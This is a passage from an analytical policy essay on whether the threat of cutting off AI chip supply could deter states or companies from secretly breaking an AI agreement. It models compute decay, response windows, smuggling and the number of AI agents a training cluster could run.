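A lead can grow even if rivals stay the same amount of time behind. Suppose the leader's pace of research doubles every six months and a rival follows the same path half a year later. The gap is initially equal to six months of progress at the original pace. It grows to twelve months' worth after half a year and twenty-four after a year. Advocates of a decisive lead have this compounding in mind. It stops if research slows down or the rival finds a shortcut.

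Outsiders may find it hard to tell how large a lead has become. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only if one includes its unreleased models. A clandestine bidder would presumably release nothing, so its rivals would have fewer products to judge it by than Anthropic's rivals do.

Theft is faster than imitation. A thief that took the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished model, while one that took only the recipe, meaning the training methods and data, would still need its own training run. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and may even get the weights. Anthropic evidently takes copying seriously, since it told METR that the redactions were meant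 to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

A secret project would be harder to steal from than a company with thousands of staff and customers. But it would lose part of that protection once inspectors found the tampering, because foreign intelligence services would then know where to look.

An agreement that limited training runs would hardly bind the bidder's rivals once the bidder had broken it. They could use all their installed chips for the race and keep buying more, while the bidder could not. If the bidder had 100,000 chips and the countries opposing it had 2 million between them, the bidder's better algorithms would have to make up for a twentyfold disadvantage in hardware. They might do so for a while, but this would become harder as rivals copied some of them.

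The third link therefore looks much weaker than the first two. It would be strongest if the acceleration were very steep, because a six-month delay could then be too long for imitation or theft to help.

### Would a lead in AI overcome nuclear weapons?

A state with a large and growing lead in AI would still have to turn it into power over other states, some of which have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that it could, and they distinguish two levels of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could upset the nuclear balance itself and leave its rivals at its mercy.

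They suggest several ways to reach the second level. AI might make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines carrying nuclear missiles could no longer hide. It might locate every mobile launcher on land, confuse an enemy's commanders with elaborate deceptions, or produce a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. There may be other weapons that nobody has yet imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, and compare the only state to have it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

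Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani took the opposite view in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), arguing that a disarming strike would remain an enormous gamble. *Demonstrating Restraint* agrees that such a strike would be difficult, because a set of demanding technical conditions would all have to hold at once for the attacker to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

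Suppose the victim has ten missile submarines at sea, any one of which could destroy many cities, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each of them. If the chances are independent, the attacker would sink all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent confident of sinking all ten, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each one.

The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent. A technique that can find one may well find them all, which would improve the attacker's odds. But it could also fail against all of them at once, perhaps because of an unforeseen countermeasure, and no rehearsal could settle beforehand whether it would work. An attacker that expected the loss from retaliation to be 99 times as large as the gain from victory would have to be 99 per cent sure of success before striking.

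Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly reply that countermeasures take years to build, and that a state with superintelligence might develop the means of attack much faster than others could adapt. But the state would still have to build the weapons. Even if AI could design a sensor network that covers an ocean, somebody would have to manufacture the sensors and put them in the water, where rivals might notice them. On present evidence, the strategic monopoly seems unlikely to be easier to achieve than the first three links.

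A bidder might not need to go that far to escape the loss of its chip supply. It would only need to compel the sellers to resume deliveries, which subnuclear dominance might allow. A government whose power grid had just failed under a cyberattack might lift its chip embargo rather than risk another attack, and it could hardly make a credible threat of nuclear war over the dispute. But this coercion would have to work on several governments at once, including the US government, and they could retaliate with cyberattacks or conventional force. It would also have to work repeatedly, because the sellers could stop deliveries again whenever the pressure eased.

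### What a leader might believe

The first two links are plausible for a leading developer, the third is doubtful, and the fourth is improbable against rivals with secure nuclear forces. The whole chain is therefore unlikely to hold, but nobody can show that its probability is below 2 per cent, the level at which a very large prize would start to tempt a bidder.

A leader deciding whether to bid would rely on his own estimate, and leaders had plenty of reasons to raise theirs in late 2026. Chinese readers, for example, learned of the new forecasts within two days. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), opened with the prediction that superhuman AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also reproduced METR's finding that Anthropic's annual gain on its index had risen from about 15 points to about 29. The article explained that the 80 per cent attributed to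 AI was a guess and that the public version of the report lacked key evidence.

People can interpret that missing evidence in different ways. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted material makes a stronger case. An adviser to a rival government could draw the same inference and conclude that the Americans were further ahead than they admitted. Another adviser could suspect that a company about to sell shares was exaggerating. The public evidence cannot settle the disagreement, so leaders may well follow whichever adviser they already trust.

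Officials may also see a company's achievement as its government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. A government that thinks this way might see an acceleration at Anthropic as the start of an American bid for decisive advantage, and start planning its own.

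The threat can fail because a leader changes his mind about one link, even if the chips and the penalty stay the same. Suppose he gives the first, third and fourth links chances of 90, 60 and 40 per cent. If he gives the second 50 per cent, the whole chain has a 10.8 per cent chance of holding, which is below the 16.7 per cent threshold, so the threat of lost supply deters him. If the news from Anthropic leads him to raise the second link to 80 per cent, the chance for the whole chain rises to 17.3 per cent and he goes ahead.

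*Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a state's intentions may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. The warning is about the United States after it has obtained powerful AI, but it applies equally to a state that tampers with its chips for some limited gain and finds that the resulting model is better than it expected. Such a state would not have planned a bid for decisive advantage when it weighed the penalty for tampering. By the time it considered one, it would already have committed the violation, so the threat of that penalty would do little to deter it.

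### Why a temporary lead is not enough

A decisive strategic advantage has to last. If rivals catch up after a few years, the bidder is again an ordinary state that needs chips, and the sellers can still refuse to supply them.

The repeated game from the previous section can include a temporary lead. The contractors earned 3 per round if they complied and 1 per round under punishment. Suppose a bidder earns *v* per round while its lead lasts, for *k* rounds, and 1 per round for ever after. Compliance is then at least as good as bidding if

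δ^*k* ≥ (*v* − 3)/(*v* − 1).

In this example, each round lasts three months, and the bidder values each quarter at 95 per cent of the one before. If the lead is worth 5 per quarter, bidding is better than complying only if the lead lasts more than thirteen quarters. If it is worth 13 per quarter, four quarters are enough. If the lead is permanent, the weight on what follows it (δ^*k*) shrinks to zero, and bidding is better whenever the lead is worth more than 3 per quarter.

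If the lead is temporary, losing future chips is again a penalty, though it may not be enough to deter a bid. The shorter the lead and the smaller its rewards, the more the lost chips matter. This assumes that sellers maintain the embargo after the lead ends.

*Demonstrating Restraint* notes that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be temporary, because they would either catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage. A government considering a bid for decisive advantage could likewise expect its own lead to be temporary, and decide that a few years ahead would not be worth the consequences.

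But a leader who expected his lead to fade would also have a reason to use it quickly. The United States faced that choice after 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. The United States did not attack, and its monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. A more ruthless government might have tried to make the advantage permanent, and one that had already broken an agreement to get ahead might be more inclined to try.

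The bidder would have to maintain its lead with ageing hardware. Sellers could stop deliveries as soon as they discovered the tampering, and the bidder's existing chips would then wear out while its rivals kept buying new ones.

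## How fast and how hard would a supply cut-off bite?

A violator that loses its chip supply falls behind mostly because its rivals keep adding chips, and only slightly because its own wear out. The chips it already has, including the cluster used for the illicit run, keep working unless the sellers can disable them remotely, for instance by refusing to renew an operating licence.

After a supply cut-off, existing AI chips would keep working for some time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database gives their working life as "several years". The exact figure is disputed, but many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. The database does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because the stock has grown so fast that they make little difference.

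In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was about sixfold a year. If sales grow steadily for long enough, the installed stock of chips grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of total computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

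An owner that keeps up with that pace will have bought about 60 per cent of its computing power in the past year. If it misses the next year's deliveries, it forgoes new computing power equal to about one and a half times what it has now.

### Two rivals, one without deliveries

Suppose two rivals start with equal computing power. Sellers stop supplying one of them, and it loses 10 per cent of its chips a year to failures. The other doubles its stock every nine months. After *t* years, the violator's share of its rival's computing power is

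0.9^*t* / 2^(*t*/0.75).

That comes to about 60 per cent after six months, 36 per cent after a year and 13 per cent after two. The failure rate and the rival's steady growth are both assumptions, so the table shows what happens when they change.

| Assumptions | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of chips fail a year, rival doubles every 9 months | 60% | 36% | 13% |
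| No chips fail | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 30% of chips fail a year | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| Rival doubles every 18 months | 75% | 57% | 32% |
| Violator smuggles in one chip for every five its rival adds | 67% | 47% | 28% |

The chips' failure rate matters little. Even if the violator's chips lasted forever, it would have less than a sixth of its rival's compute after two years. The penalty depends much more on how fast the rival's compute grows, so it would weaken if the AI boom slowed. Smuggling also weakens it, since a fairly modest illicit supply more than doubles the violator's share after two years.

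A supply cut-off would not stop the training run, because even if deliveries ended on the run's first day, a violator would still have 97 per cent of its chips after 90 days.

The penalty has more time to take effect during the research that follows the run. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper also cites published forecasts of this interval, which have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, the violator would have 46 per cent of its rival's compute after 9 months, 21 per cent after 18 months and about 2.5 per cent after 3.6 years.

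Research slows by less than these compute shares fall. If its pace rises with the square root of compute, as the paper assumes, a violator with 36 per cent of its rival's compute still works at 60 per cent of the rival's pace. To keep up, its illicit model would have to make research on each chip productive enough to raise the overall pace 1.7 times after one year and 2.8 times after two. A bidder that expects to finish within nine months may think it can keep up, but one that expects to need three years should be much less confident.

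### The penalty starts late

So far the example assumes that deliveries stop when the bid begins. In practice, someone has to detect the violation and establish who is responsible, and then governments have to agree on the penalty. Shipments may also already be on their way.

The American export rule of November 2026 suggests that a government can issue new restrictions quickly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains that the department could skip prior public comment because it issued the measure as an "interim final rule". But data centres already serving the customers the rule targets have 90 days to obtain a licence, and some shipments already en route have a 30-day exemption, according to the law firm Morrison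 Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Enforcing a rule can take longer than writing it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that in the largest known case of chip smuggling into China, there was a long gap between the official hold on shipments to a suspected front company and the indictment that made the allegations public. Governments also reverse their rules. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system, and the November rule formally rescinded most of it.

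Suppose the illicit run takes 90 days and inspectors find the evidence 30 days after it ends, which is the target in Shavit's scheme. Attribution and a decision take another 60 days, and the last shipments arrive 30 days after that. Deliveries end seven months after the bid began. If the violator has kept buying at the same rate as its rival, by then it has 71 per cent more computing power than when it started, and the two are still level. The violator's computing power then falls to 60 per cent of its rival's in month 13, 36 per cent in month 19 and 13 per cent in month 31.

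Some chips will also come into use after the last delivery, because buyers need time to install them. The delay depends partly on whether a building is ready. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt facility allows 12 months.

A state planning a bid could also stockpile chips in advance. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might do this before the ban begins, and a state expecting a supply cut-off would have the same reason to. In the example, a violator that had twice its rival's stock when deliveries stopped would stay ahead for about eight months.

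The longest delay would come from a training run on chips that inspectors did not know existed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A bidder might keep each site below that level by splitting the 32,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations among several sites, but it would then have to train one model across distant buildings.

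### Why the response window shrinks

The response window is the time between the start of a violation and the moment others can no longer counter it. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how this window can shrink while everyone is keeping the agreement.

In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause their work on more capable AI. The follower can cheat by secretly resuming. It then advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the spread of the leader's methods, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the follower's own research closes *a* per month and diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of what is left, the time it needs to catch up is

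(1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

Diffusion is quick at first but slows as the follower catches up, and closing the rest of the gap depends on the follower's own research. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that is six months ahead.

This formula holds *a* constant. In the full model, *a* grows because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that starts cheating after complying for a year has the same capability as before but far more compute, so it needs only 8.61 months to catch up, or 5.74 months if it complies for two years first.

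A fixed deadline for responding therefore becomes too long as the pause goes on. Suppose the parties promise to detect and answer any violation within a year, which is just fast enough at the start. If the follower begins to cheat at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they are still within the deadline, but the follower passed the leader more than a month earlier.

The paper also works out how much monitoring would deter the follower. Suppose inspectors have a steady chance *m* per month of discovering a secret programme, and the window lasts *w* months. They then catch the cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). In the paper's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. A cheat that inspectors catch in time ends up in the race, so compliance is at least as good as cheating if

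e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

or *mw* ≥ 0.383. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries per month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once cooperation is worth less than the 1.0 that each country gets from racing, neither will pay for the monitoring. In the example, this happens at month 18.9. It happens earlier if the other country needs time after detection to restart its own programme, at month 14.8 with a one-month delay and month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

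These dates depend heavily on the inputs. The paper's payoffs are illustrative, and it assumes that every finding is true and public and that compute doubles every six months. With Epoch AI's figure of nine months, the window would shrink more slowly. Even where the follower is only just deterred, inspectors would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time. That might satisfy a government that decides by expected value, but it would not reassure its neighbours much.

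In the model, losing the lead is also decisive, but taking the lead is a lower bar than gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In the main calibration, a follower could overtake the leader while it waited out the full 36-month pause, and the leader would still be first to reach an AI model better than human scientists, at month 39.6. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the follower would have to do something irreversible with its lead before then.

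In the model, the injured country responds by restarting its own programme, not by cutting off the cheating country's chips. But the paper tests slower growth in the follower's computing resources as a separate policy. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time by only 1.3 months, from 12 to 13.3, whereas halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. An immediate and complete cut-off would stop research capacity from growing, which in the same equations gives an initial catch-up time of about 15 months. For a follower that begins to cheat at month 24, the catch-up time is about 6.6 months with the cut-off and 5.74 without it.

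Even a perfectly timed cut-off adds only about three months to the response window if it comes early in the pause, and less than one month if it comes later. By then the follower already has the compute it needs, much of it delivered by the sellers during the pause. Continued supply is the reward for keeping the agreement, but it also adds to the stock of installed chips that would keep running after a cut-off. An agreement that limited everyone's purchases would slow this buildup but make compliance less attractive.

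The window is shorter from the start when rivals are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two countries are equally capable, whichever one cheats is ahead immediately, so an agreement can hold only if a decisive advantage requires a substantial lead. In the example, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if the required lead is twelve months, but it can't begin if the required lead is six months.

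### Who has supply to lose?

The threat is weakest against the state that controls production. Nvidia is an American company, and the US government is very unlikely to embargo its own country. In principle, the foreign firms that make Nvidia's chips and the machines used to produce them could refuse to supply the United States if it broke an agreement. But their governments would have to confront a much stronger ally, and would probably have to act together. Finke assumes that, unless countries can halt one another's AI development directly, "only minor material factors" will bind the great powers to an agreement, and that they will comply mainly to protect their reputations. That seems about right for the United States.

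China is in a different position, because the United States already denies it the best chips. The November rule also restricts its remote access to them. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

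The remaining legal supply is small and unreliable. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the third quarter but no longer ships them. China had also restricted the trade itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes how Beijing approved the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chip one buyer at a time, while Chinese chips took over the domestic market. A government that turns away imports to help its own chip makers also becomes less vulnerable to a supply cut-off.

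China's domestic supply of chips still falls well short of what American companies can buy. Huawei has built a data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* puts the site's capacity at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't show China's total output, but it does suggest that domestic production leaves a large gap.

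Smugglers have filled part of that gap. Epoch AI's smuggling study estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting chips that left legitimate channels gave a median of about 530,000, and estimating sales on the Chinese grey market gave about 700,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, although many of those allegations remain unproven.

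The uncertainty comes mainly from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median guess is that authorities and journalists detect a quarter of it. Trade statistics provide a separate hint of undetected smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

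Supply denial would have to work through the same enforcement system, so smuggling indicates how many chips might still get through a cut-off. Enforcement may improve. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews a researcher who helped compare ways of checking where chips are. The most cost-effective was to measure how long signals take to travel between a chip and trusted servers. Such checks would flag missing chips sooner and raise smugglers' costs, but the researcher said that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

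An actor in China's position has less to lose because the sellers have already imposed most of the penalty. If export controls, domestic production and smuggling reduce the value of the supply still at risk from 100 to 20, the earlier threshold of 16.7 per cent falls to 3.8 per cent. The value at risk may fall by less than this, since the chips that China can't make at home are the hardest to replace.

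Such an actor also has fewer resources for its bid. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips and attribute 1.12 million of them to China. That is easily enough for a run on 32,000 chips, but China would be at a severe disadvantage in the research race that followed. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

An importing state with no chip industry of its own has the most to lose from a cut-off. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there might end up elsewhere. None of these countries could easily replace a lost American supply. The threat is therefore strongest against states that are among the least likely to attempt a bid, unless one of them has built up a very large stock of chips and recruited people who know how to use them.

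Companies are more exposed to a supply cut-off than states. An AI developer that could not buy new chips would lose customers and staff to competitors that were doubling their capacity every nine months. Designing its own chips would not protect it, since TSMC would probably still have to make them, and even Google gets the chips it designs through Broadcom, an American supplier. A company's government can also seize its hardware, which gives the company further reason not to cheat.

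The November rule already uses something very like supply denial against companies. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already serving Chinese firms must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". A company can therefore lose access to future chips for serving Chinese firms without a licence, even if no one tampers with a chip. That threat should work fairly well on a cloud company that plans to expand.

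The threat of a cut-off will work less well on a front company. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that was sending them on to China. A firm that exists only to pass on chips loses little when sellers blacklist it, because the people behind it can set up another. This is similar to Shavell's case of a potential injurer who escapes liability because he has few assets.

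Cutting off the supply of new chips leaves existing capacity intact, unless the chips are rented. A customer that uses chips in someone else's data centre can lose access as soon as the operator closes its account. James reports that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent may each have up to 100,000 H200s under American licences, but must keep most of them outside mainland China. Those chips would be far more exposed to a cut-off than chips in Beijing, so a bidder would presumably avoid relying on them.

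### Can sellers withhold more than chips?

One reply is that even China still has much to lose. Its chip factories use foreign machines that need spare parts and maintenance, and only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. If sellers also withheld parts, maintenance and memory, they could reduce China's domestic chip output as well as its imports. They could also refuse to repair chips they had already sold. In the earlier example, if this raised the annual failure rate from 10 to 30 per cent, the violator's compute after two years would be 8 per cent of its rival's instead of 13 per cent.

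This makes the threat much larger, but it also requires more governments to cooperate. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to companies in allied countries. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), the bill covers an older generation of lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, and support for equipment China already has. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls.

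Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency, says that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers. ASML is Dutch, and its German suppliers include Zeiss and Trumpf. The EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". These governments might react differently to proof that China had broken an AI agreement than to an American bill that would cost them business in peacetime. But they would still have to agree, and 150 days is longer than the 90-day training run.

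Withholding equipment also takes longer to have an effect than withholding chips, because a factory can keep working until a machine breaks down, and the chips it has already produced remain in use. This makes it a weak threat to a government that expects to gain a decisive advantage within a year, though it is a serious one to a country that wants a chip industry in five years.

Governments also can't threaten to withhold what they have already stopped selling. If the MATCH Act became law and the allies complied, China would lose machines and maintenance whether or not it tampered with a chip, and sellers would have less left to withhold if it made a bid. They could restore the threat by resuming sales under an agreement, but that would also add to the chips China could use for a bid.

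## Would the winner still need new chips to use what it had trained?

Running a trained model takes chips. A bidder that hoped to use its model to transform its research, industry or armed forces might need far more chips to run the model than to train it. It would then still depend on chip sellers after winning, so the threat of losing supply might deter it after all.

The best reply to the case against relying on supply denial is that the winner would still need new chips to use the model it had trained. The strength of this reply depends on how much the winner could run on the chips it already had, and on what it wanted the model to do.

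### What could the training cluster run?

Training a model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on *D* tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6*ND* operations. Running the model takes about 2*N* operations for each token it reads or writes. In the time that training took, the same chips working at the same efficiency can therefore process

6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D*

tokens. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model costs more to run but also needed a larger cluster to train it.

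Suppose the bidder uses 10^26 operations to train a model on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days. The model would have about 1.1 trillion parameters. After training, the same cluster could process 45 trillion tokens with it every 90 days, or half a trillion a day. If an AI agent uses 5 million tokens a day, the cluster could run 100,000 agents, or 10,000 if it operated at a tenth of its training efficiency.

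A bidder that owned 100,000 chips and had trained on 32,000 of them could run about three times as many agents on all its chips as on the training chips alone. The largest known training run as of mid-2026 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. With a larger training run, the number of agents would grow more slowly than the cluster, because each agent would run a larger model. If a developer used five times as much training compute and enlarged the model and its training data in step, each would grow by the square root of five, so a cluster five times as large would run only about 2.2 times as many agents.

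The formula needs several corrections, the first for efficiency. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips running OpenAI's models achieve 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, compared with the 40 per cent assumed earlier for training. That would put the number of agents between 12,500 and 75,000.

Recent models reason in writing before they answer, which raises the number of tokens each agent uses, and those tokens take as much computing to generate as any others. In METR's software tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that would take a person an hour. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, so 5 million is a reasonable guess for current models. A more capable model might need to reason for much longer to do its best work. If each agent used 50 million tokens a day, and the cluster ran them at a tenth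 of the efficiency it reached in training, it could run only 1,000 agents.

Agents also read much more than they write. If an agent writes 5 million tokens a day and reads 25 for each one, it reads 125 million a day. Operators avoid most of this work by storing the results of earlier reading. Even if they avoid 80 per cent of it, the agent processes 30 million tokens a day (25 million read and 5 million written), and the cluster can run about 17,000 agents at full efficiency instead of 100,000.

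Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successful attempts, changes the calculation in the other direction. If half of the 10^26 operations go to practice and the other half to training on 15 trillion tokens, the model can have only half as many parameters, so the cluster can run twice as many copies. But developers also use this kind of practice to teach models to reason at length, so each copy may well use more tokens.

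Memory is harder to account for. To generate a token, the chips must fetch the model's weights and a cache of the agent's session from memory. One fetch of the weights can serve hundreds of agents, but each agent needs its own cache, which grows as the session continues. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes how operators have to move parts of these caches to slower memory when sessions get long.

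Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) accounts for memory by modelling how fast Nvidia's recent chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, and checking the predicted speeds against 111 real tests. Kimi has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of these chips, with 72 chips in each. Together, these racks could write about 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens to read, but only 500 million if each had 128,000.

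A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 180 such racks for 90 days. If the racks performed like the average rack in Epoch AI's estimate, they could run the following numbers of agents after training.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per day | Agents writing 1 million a day | Agents writing 5 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6.5 trillion | 6.5 million | 1.3 million |
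| 25,000 | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 million | 390,000 |
| 128,000 | 160 billion | 160,000 | 32,000 |

The two rates of use come from Epoch AI's estimates that Meta's employees each use about 1 million output tokens a day and that some Apple engineers may use up to about 5 million. An agent writing continuously at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users will accept, would produce about 3 million a day.

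Kimi is probably much smaller than a model that could win a decisive advantage. A model with ten times as many active parameters might support about a tenth as many agents, which would reduce the lowest figure in the table to around 3,000.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models, enough to do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that AI could do, with a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to 300 million. At that rate, a cluster of 32,000 H100s, a fifteenth of the size, could do the work of about 470,000 people, with a range from 27,000 to 20 million. A cruder method, which compares the chips' computing power with that of a human brain, gives only about 7,000 people.

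These estimates agree only roughly, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right because they share a source and many assumptions. Based on them, the training cluster could plausibly run between several thousand and several hundred thousand copies of a large new model.

### Is that enough for research?

A few thousand agents would be a large research staff. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. According to the essay *Counting AGIs*, current progress comes from the work of thousands to tens of thousands of people, and a similar number of human-level AI workers would probably speed it up substantially. The essay also lists reasons why this might not lead straight to superintelligence.

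The bidder would run short of chips for experiments before it ran short of AI researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which a leading company at the end of 2027 runs a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Running them takes only 6 per cent of the company's computing power, while the experiments they design take 35 per cent. The forecast relies on large efficiency gains that may not happen, but the proportions are still useful. If the bidder divided 100,000 chips the same way, it would have 6,000 to run AI researchers and 35,000 for their experiments. By the first calculation above, the 6,000 chips could run about 19,000 agents, or 1,900 at a tenth of the efficiency.

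Existing companies also use a lot of computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of the total.

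A cut-off would therefore hurt a bidder whose plan depended on a long research race. In the earlier example, its rivals had 2 million chips to its 100,000. By the square-root rule, the bidder would work at about 22 per cent of its rivals' pace unless its model was better than theirs. Missing further deliveries would widen this gap, but it would already be very large.

The research staff's own use of AI is also growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. This pace cannot last long, since a year of it would mean a 4,096-fold increase, but it suggests that researchers who have useful agents find work for many more.

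### Evidence that a winner would run short

Outside research, companies already want to run more AI than their chips allow. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025.

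This is good evidence that AI companies depend on new chips, but weaker evidence that a bidder would, because a bidder could abandon paying customers and keep its chips for its most important work. The demand estimate also relies on how many tokens companies process, which does not show how large the models were or how much of the work was worth doing.

Running an economy on the training cluster would be much harder. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate how many agents could run on all the AI chips that manufacturers could make between 2025 and 2027. With the best models, those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. A bidder with 100,000 agents running day and night would have the hours of about 420,000 employees, or 0.3 per cent of the low estimate. A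 bidder that planned to outproduce the rest of the world would therefore need a great many new chips.

New chips are also disproportionately good at running agents. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. In the earlier example of a supply cut-off, the violator had 36 per cent of its rival's raw computing power after a year. If the rival's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while the violator lost a tenth of its chips, the violator would have about 20 per cent of the rival's capacity to run agents. A cut-off would therefore hurt a bidder that needs to run many agents more than the figures for raw computing power suggest.

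A rival that could run more copies of its model could use them to defend itself. If it had twenty times the computing power and a model of similar size, it could run twenty agents for each one the bidder ran. They could find and repair weaknesses in its software, watch for signs of an attack, or work on countermeasures. Even if one of the bidder's agents did the work of ten of the rival's, the rival would get twice as much done.

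That comparison assumes that many weaker agents can replace one better agent. They can when a job is easy to divide, such as searching a large body of software. But Epoch AI points out that there are many tasks AI cannot do, however much computing power it uses. If the bidder's model could design a weapon that no other model could, twenty copies of an inferior model would be no substitute.

### Why the chips it already has may be enough

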